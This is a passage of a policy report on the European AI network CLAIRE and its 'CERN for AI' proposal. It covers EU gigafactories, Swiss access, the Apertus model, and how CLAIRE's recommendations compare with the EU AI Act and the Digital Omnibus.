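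Switzerland has also joined EuroHPC, and EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists a Swiss representative. Switzerland cannot host a gigafactory, because the sites have to be in EU countries, but people and organisations in any country that takes part in EuroHPC will be able to use them. EuroHPC JU said before the call opened that companies from those countries could join the bidding groups, subject to the EU's security interests. Chavarriaga's hope of access to European computing centres therefore looks realistic.

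Switzerland will also provide computing power to the rest of Europe. Under the HEARTS project, it runs one of 13 "antennas" of the EU's AI factories, the smaller computing centres that came before the gigafactories. CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, says the project will open its Alps supercomputer to users from Switzerland and the rest of Europe, including startups and public bodies. The project will work on weather forecasting and sensitive health data. This is close to the exchange Chavarriaga had in mind, though there is no sign that he or CLAIRE's Swiss office arranged it.

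Formal access may not be enough to get Swiss groups into projects. Euresearch (2026), which advises Swiss applicants, reports that some fear their high costs will make a bid less likely to win. It calls this fear unfounded because the Commission knows that salaries differ between countries. Euresearch has an interest in encouraging applications, but the rules support its view, since evaluators are meant to judge what a partner contributes.

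The larger risk is still political. The research agreement is part of a package of treaties between Switzerland and the EU, and Rizzoli warned in 2025 that things would go back to "square one" if the deal collapsed. In September 2026 the Swiss Senate backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026), and it has since gone to the House. The European Parliament approved the package in November with 584 votes in favour (Le News, *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland*, 2026).

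Switzerland has reason to invest in AI computing at home whatever happens to the treaties. In May 2026, the Swiss Science Council (2026) called for a national AI computing strategy that would connect regional, national and international facilities. It wanted long-term funding because short projects cannot sustain a computing centre. A Swiss group that can prepare its work on a national machine will also get more out of its time on a European one.

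### Is CERN a good model?

People who call for a CERN for AI want different things. When GCSP announced a debate on the proposal, it asked whether the centre should train the most advanced models, develop socially useful applications or do basic and safety research. It also asked whether it should be one facility, a network or just a way of sharing money. CLAIRE wants most of these together. Its 2018 plan includes robots and farming, and the 2023 moonshot adds rivals to commercial chatbots and progress on climate change, health and inequality. A centre with all these aims would have trouble choosing between them when computing time ran short.

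The comparison with physics is also imperfect. No company wanted to build a particle collider, so CERN never had to outbid one for staff or equipment. A collider can also produce good science for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. CLAIRE's reading list even includes a 2023 letter to the Financial Times headlined "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric — don't be fooled".

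CLAIRE partly answered this in its June 2023 statement, which proposed "pre-competitive" development, the stage before companies turn results into rival products. Public money makes sense at that stage because everyone can use the results and no single firm has much reason to pay for them. But the moonshot goes beyond that stage, because a European alternative to ChatGPT is a product that would have to compete with ChatGPT for users.

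The gigafactories show how slowly Europe can move even when it is only buying computers. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025. EuroHPC planned to invite bids in February 2026 or later and did so at the end of July, with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then moved the deadline for one of the call's two parts to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) had given mid-2028 as the date for the centres to be running. That date now looks optimistic for at least some of them, and even meeting it would leave less than three years to reach the moonshot's goal for 2030. CLAIRE had suggested funding researchers on their track record instead of requiring long proposals, which would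 save scientists time but would not speed up governments' budget decisions.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a more detailed design that deals with several of these problems. The institution would have one main purpose, trustworthy general-purpose AI, and would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years. Switzerland would be a candidate for founding membership, along with the UK and Canada.

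The Centre for Future Generations takes as its model ARPA, the American agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom to hire people, award grants and choose partners, but they would first have to defend their plans before independent experts, and projects would have fixed time limits. At least a quarter of the money and computing would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. The Centre accepts that most programmes might fail, but thinks the institution would be worthwhile even if only about one in ten met its goal. That may be true, but it would be hard to defend in a budget debate.

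The blueprint differs most from CLAIRE's plan on staffing. Some programmes would work through partner laboratories across Europe, much as CLAIRE wants. But Petropoulos and colleagues want permanent teams on site for building large models and for research that attackers could misuse, because that work depends on people staying together and keeping secrets. Permanent teams are the better choice if the aim is for Europe to train leading models, while CLAIRE's visiting scientists make more sense for raising the level of research across the continent. The blueprint also explains that more computing alone would not be enough, because the EU's AI factories have no research strategy of their own. The same criticism applies to the much larger gigafactories, since their industrial operators will sell computing to users with very different goals.

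Switzerland has meanwhile tested part of the idea on a small scale. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS trained Apertus, a public language model, and released it in September 2025. While training was under way, EPFL machine learning professor Martin Jaggi said in the university's *Switzerland and AI* (2025) that the model was being trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, whereas the data for a model from Meta was about 90% English. The team also wanted to disclose what data it included and what it left out, which commercial developers have little reason to do.

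EPFL expected training Apertus to take about three million GPU hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip. A gigafactory with 100,000 similar chips could do that much computing in 30 hours. Apertus therefore provides little evidence about whether a public centre could match the leading companies, and EPFL accepted that Switzerland could not compete with American spending. But Apertus is good evidence that public researchers with enough computing can build an open model for needs that the market neglects. The project relied on two universities and a national supercomputer, so it supports CLAIRE's case for public computing more than its case for a central European hub.

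## What has CLAIRE asked of the EU, and what did the EU do?

CLAIRE has no vote on EU policy, so it has to persuade policymakers. It answers the Commission's public consultations, publishes open letters and statements such as the one from June 2023, and takes part in projects and partnerships that the EU co-funds.

A consultation is the easiest route but probably the weakest, because anyone can respond. According to JD Supra, a legal analysis website, the Commission had received 304 responses to its draft AI Act when feedback closed on 6 August 2021. An open letter can carry more weight if several organisations sign it. During the negotiations over Horizon Europe's budget, CLAIRE, ELLIS and the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) jointly called on the European Parliament and national governments to reject any cuts.

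CLAIRE has a more direct role in EU projects. The EU funded four networks of AI research centres and a project called VISION to coordinate them. One of the networks, TAILOR, worked on trustworthy AI that combines learning with reasoning, an approach CLAIRE had long recommended.

CLAIRE also has a seat in Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association. CLAIRE announced that Adra and the Commission had signed a partnership to invest €2.6 billion together. *The European Language Technology Landscape in 2020* (2020) describes CLAIRE as deeply involved in preparing this partnership, and people from CLAIRE, ELLIS, EurAI and two other AI initiatives contributed to the draft documents. The partnership is probably CLAIRE's best way to influence the EU, since the partners can influence what the money is for before anyone applies for it.

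### The 2020 response to the White Paper

The Commission's White Paper on AI, a discussion document published on 19 February 2020, proposed more support for AI and new rules for its riskier uses. CLAIRE largely endorsed it in a response with ten main recommendations, half of which concern money and the economy. *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (AIhub, 2020) lists them in full.

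CLAIRE wanted fast, substantial investment alongside the new rules, including in basic research. It argued that Europe could not lead in regulating AI without leading in AI itself. In one sense this was wrong, since the EU went on to pass the AI Act while depending on American models. But regulators need independent experts who understand the systems, and public research is one way to train them.

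CLAIRE wanted the money to go to researchers with a strong record in AI or clear potential, through simpler procedures. It asked for public projects that could compete with large American and Chinese companies but focused on society's needs. It also wanted policies that took account of entrepreneurs and private capital and helped European industry adopt AI.

CLAIRE proposed defining AI as methods that show key aspects of behaviour people consider intelligent in humans. It warned that an unusual definition could make both funding and regulation miss their target. The worry was reasonable, but CLAIRE's own definition would be hard to use in law. For example, it could cover pocket calculators, which nobody wants to regulate, because mental arithmetic is a sign of intelligence in humans.

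CLAIRE also asked for investment in public awareness, so that people would have realistic expectations of AI and a realistic sense of its risks.

CLAIRE's most practical recommendations were on auditing and certification. It wanted developers to deal with ethics while designing a system, as many already did with privacy and safety. This would need standards, ways of measuring compliance, and institutions to audit, inspect and certify AI. These recommendations cover accountability, which is missing from CLAIRE's own definition of human-centred AI. CLAIRE also wanted the EU to build on its earlier work in responsible research and innovation, the approach Chavarriaga uses.

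The last recommendation set conditions for the "lighthouse centre" that the White Paper proposed. The centre should provide large-scale data and computing, and bring together enough people and resources to make a difference without permanently taking talent from places that need it. The EU should choose the site for its excellence, using politically neutral criteria that outsiders had checked. This last condition was ambitious, since in 2017 EU governments had chosen the new home of the European Medicines Agency by drawing lots after a tied vote.

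### The 2021 response to the draft AI Act

CLAIRE became much more critical once the EU had a draft law. Its ethics expert, Jeroen van den Hoven, had called the approach to regulation "measured and well-reflected" in DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world’s largest network for artificial intelligence research, welcomes new EU plan*, a press release from the day after the White Paper came out. The Commission published the draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, together with a revised plan for coordinating AI policy and investment with national governments. In response to the two documents, CLAIRE raised five major issues and twelve specific concerns, and made fourteen recommendations.

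In its published summary, CLAIRE supported the aim of protecting citizens while encouraging innovation, but thought the Commission had not struck the right balance. It thought the law was well meant but would fail to deliver the intended benefits and would have serious downsides. It considered the investment plan's goals achievable but its funding too small, and said Europe risked falling further behind.

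The complaint about money was consistent with CLAIRE's earlier demands. The European Commission planned to invest €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, which was about the yearly cost of CLAIRE's 2018 plan.

CLAIRE's summary does not specify the law's downsides, but other research bodies were more explicit. The Guild, a group of research universities, thought the draft defined AI so broadly that it could cover other technologies. In its position, which the Jagiellonian University published, it also worried about extra burdens on researchers who apply for EU money. CSC, Finland's scientific computing centre, warned in its *Feedback on the Commission’s AI Act proposal* against leaving too much room for interpretation and did not want the Act to limit the use of AI in research.

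### What the EU did

| Subject | What CLAIRE asked for in 2020 | What the EU had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Methods that show human-like intelligent behaviour | A definition based on autonomy and inference |
| Research exemption | Not among the ten recommendations | An exemption for research, with limits |
| Certification | Standards, measures, audits and inspection | Compulsory assessment of high-risk systems, with standards running late |
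| Funding | Enough to compete with large American and Chinese companies | More money, but far less than those companies spend |
| Lighthouse centre | A centre with large-scale data and computing | A "virtual" institute and plans for separate computing centres |

The definition of AI changed most clearly in the direction researchers wanted. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains that the draft listed machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches, which could have included a lot of ordinary software. The final Act drops the list and defines AI as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. But the wording closely follows the OECD's definition and doesn't use CLAIRE's comparison with humans, so the OECD is the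 more likely source.

The new definition has applied since 2 February 2025, but its limits are still uncertain. In *What do stakeholders think about the EU AI Act?*, Whittaker expects the Commission's guidance on the definition to change with practical experience.

The Act exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore study a diagnostic program on stored scans more freely than it can test it in a hospital. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that researchers could still have duties under the Act in many cases. The exemption helps CLAIRE's members, but they may need legal advice to know when it no longer covers them.

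CLAIRE's advice and the Act overlap most on certification. Before selling a high-risk system, such as a safety component or AI for certain sensitive uses, developers must show that it meets the Act's requirements. But for many of these sensitive uses, developers can do the assessment themselves, which is weaker than the outside inspection CLAIRE had in mind.

The technical standards for doing this are late. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, blames the Act's slow start on delays in setting these standards and in naming the national authorities that will enforce it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus*. It also proposed to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and to have the Commission and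 national governments promote AI literacy instead. This falls short of the public investment in awareness that CLAIRE had asked for.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the amendments matter. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* stresses that the proposal kept the Act's main duties and mostly changed timing and procedure. Amnesty International and other groups urged the Parliament and national governments to reject the text that negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026, because they thought it weakened protection for fundamental rights. The timing alone matters a good deal to anyone harmed by a high-risk system before the rules apply. But enforcing the rules without standards would have been difficult. Tests like those in Chavarriaga's certAInty project could help firms prepare in the meantime.

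Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks), restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Uuk (2026), of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed much of the draft procedure for using these powers but suggested seven improvements. The 2021 draft of the Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so CLAIRE's response to that draft is unlikely to be the reason the Act now has them.

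EU funding has increased from a low base. Agence Europe reported that RAISE, the EU's pilot for AI in science, would get €107 million, with another €600 million for computing time at the gigafactories. The Commission also aims to double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI to more than €3 billion. That would still be far below the €17 billion a year in CLAIRE's moonshot proposal.

The lighthouse centre CLAIRE asked for does not exist. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) calls RAISE a "virtual European institute". The Centre for Future Generations warned that the EU could undermine RAISE's aims by dividing its efforts.

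CAIRNE's leaders lost patience with this in early 2026. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, accused the Commission of using the name "CERN for AI" for things that were nothing like it. They listed six reasons for CERN's success:

1. An international treaty gives it legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It takes only public money and is independent of companies, individual countries and the Commission.
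3. Each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body.
4. Its funding is large and can last for decades.
5. It concentrates people, money and equipment in one place.
6. Visiting scientists take what they learn back home.

Hoos and Irgens are right that RAISE and the gigafactories lack most of these features. But the list departs from CLAIRE's 2018 plan, in which industry would have paid part of the cost. A treaty would protect the centre from budget cuts, but negotiating and ratifying one could take years, and Hoos and Irgens think the problem is urgent.

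CAIRNE's leaders now want a coalition of EU members and "like-minded countries" to found the centre, which would make it easier to include Switzerland. The proposal also suggests that they no longer expect the Commission to build what they asked for.

CAIRNE's requests on regulation have become less specific. Its current programme, *A European Vision for AI*, asks for "AI-friendly regulations" that encourage innovation and ensure ethical compliance, which both supporters and opponents of the Omnibus could agree with.

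### Did the Commission adopt CLAIRE's plan?

According to the press release of February 2020, the Commission's plan "adopts all key parts" of CLAIRE's vision. This was close to true of the White Paper, which supported human-centred AI, a broad network of research centres and a central hub. But the White Paper was only a proposal, and the Commission never built the hub. Even in that press release, Irgens said that Europe needed more short-term action to stay competitive.

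It is harder to show that the Commission got these ideas from CLAIRE. The Commission had published its AI strategy in April 2018, two months before CLAIRE's launch. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) treats CLAIRE as the most recent of three similar proposals, after ELLIS. Supporters of ELLIS and CLAIRE agreed to push together for shared computing "at Google scale".

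Of CLAIRE's requests, the hub is the one most likely to have influenced the EU. In September 2018 The Economist expected the Commission to announce a research network without a hub, but by 2020 the Commission wanted a lighthouse centre. CLAIRE campaigned for a hub throughout that time, which may well have helped, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

VISION is firmer evidence that the EU made use of CLAIRE. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes VISION as "strongly building on the success and organisation of CLAIRE". Applicants usually write these descriptions, so the praise may not be the Commission's own. But the EU paid for the project, and its coordinator was in Leiden, where Hoos was a professor. The EU evidently trusted people from CLAIRE to coordinate research, though that is a smaller achievement than changing EU policy.

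CLAIRE also stands to gain from much of its advice. More funding for researchers with a strong record would help many of the laboratories CAIRNE represents. CAIRNE offers its "gold members" a greater say in consultations and more chances to join project proposals, so some of the members who shape its advice may be especially well placed to benefit.

This doesn't make the advice wrong. The Centre for Future Generations also accepts that Europe has chronically underinvested in AI. But that alone doesn't mean research laboratories should get most of any increase, since startups and electricity supplies need investment too. CLAIRE's advice on certification is less open to this objection, though certification can also bring in research grants, as it did for certAInty.

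### Chavarriaga's part

There is no sign that Chavarriaga wrote any of these texts. The press release of February 2020 quotes Hoos, Slusallek, Irgens and van den Hoven, AIhub quotes only Hoos on the White Paper response, and CLAIRE's summary of its 2021 response names no authors. Chavarriaga may have commented on a draft, since he was already running the Swiss office and Irgens had promised the Commission feedback from CLAIRE's wider community. The recommendations on responsible innovation and certification fit his interests well, but many other researchers had the same interests.

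His own published advice is mostly about how firms should prepare for AI law. He wants the law to protect users and settle who is liable, but has said little else about how strict it should be. The Swiss government has chosen a narrower approach than the EU's. CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention* reports that in February 2025 the government confirmed plans to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and adapt Swiss law to it, with further work on sectors such as healthcare and transport. SATW's opinion article *Regulation meets innovation* also favours rules for each sector that follow established international standards.

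Swiss firms that sell AI systems in the EU must comply with the AI Act whatever their own government decides. Chavarriaga's advice to start early therefore already applies to them, though postponing the high-risk rules would give some of them more time.
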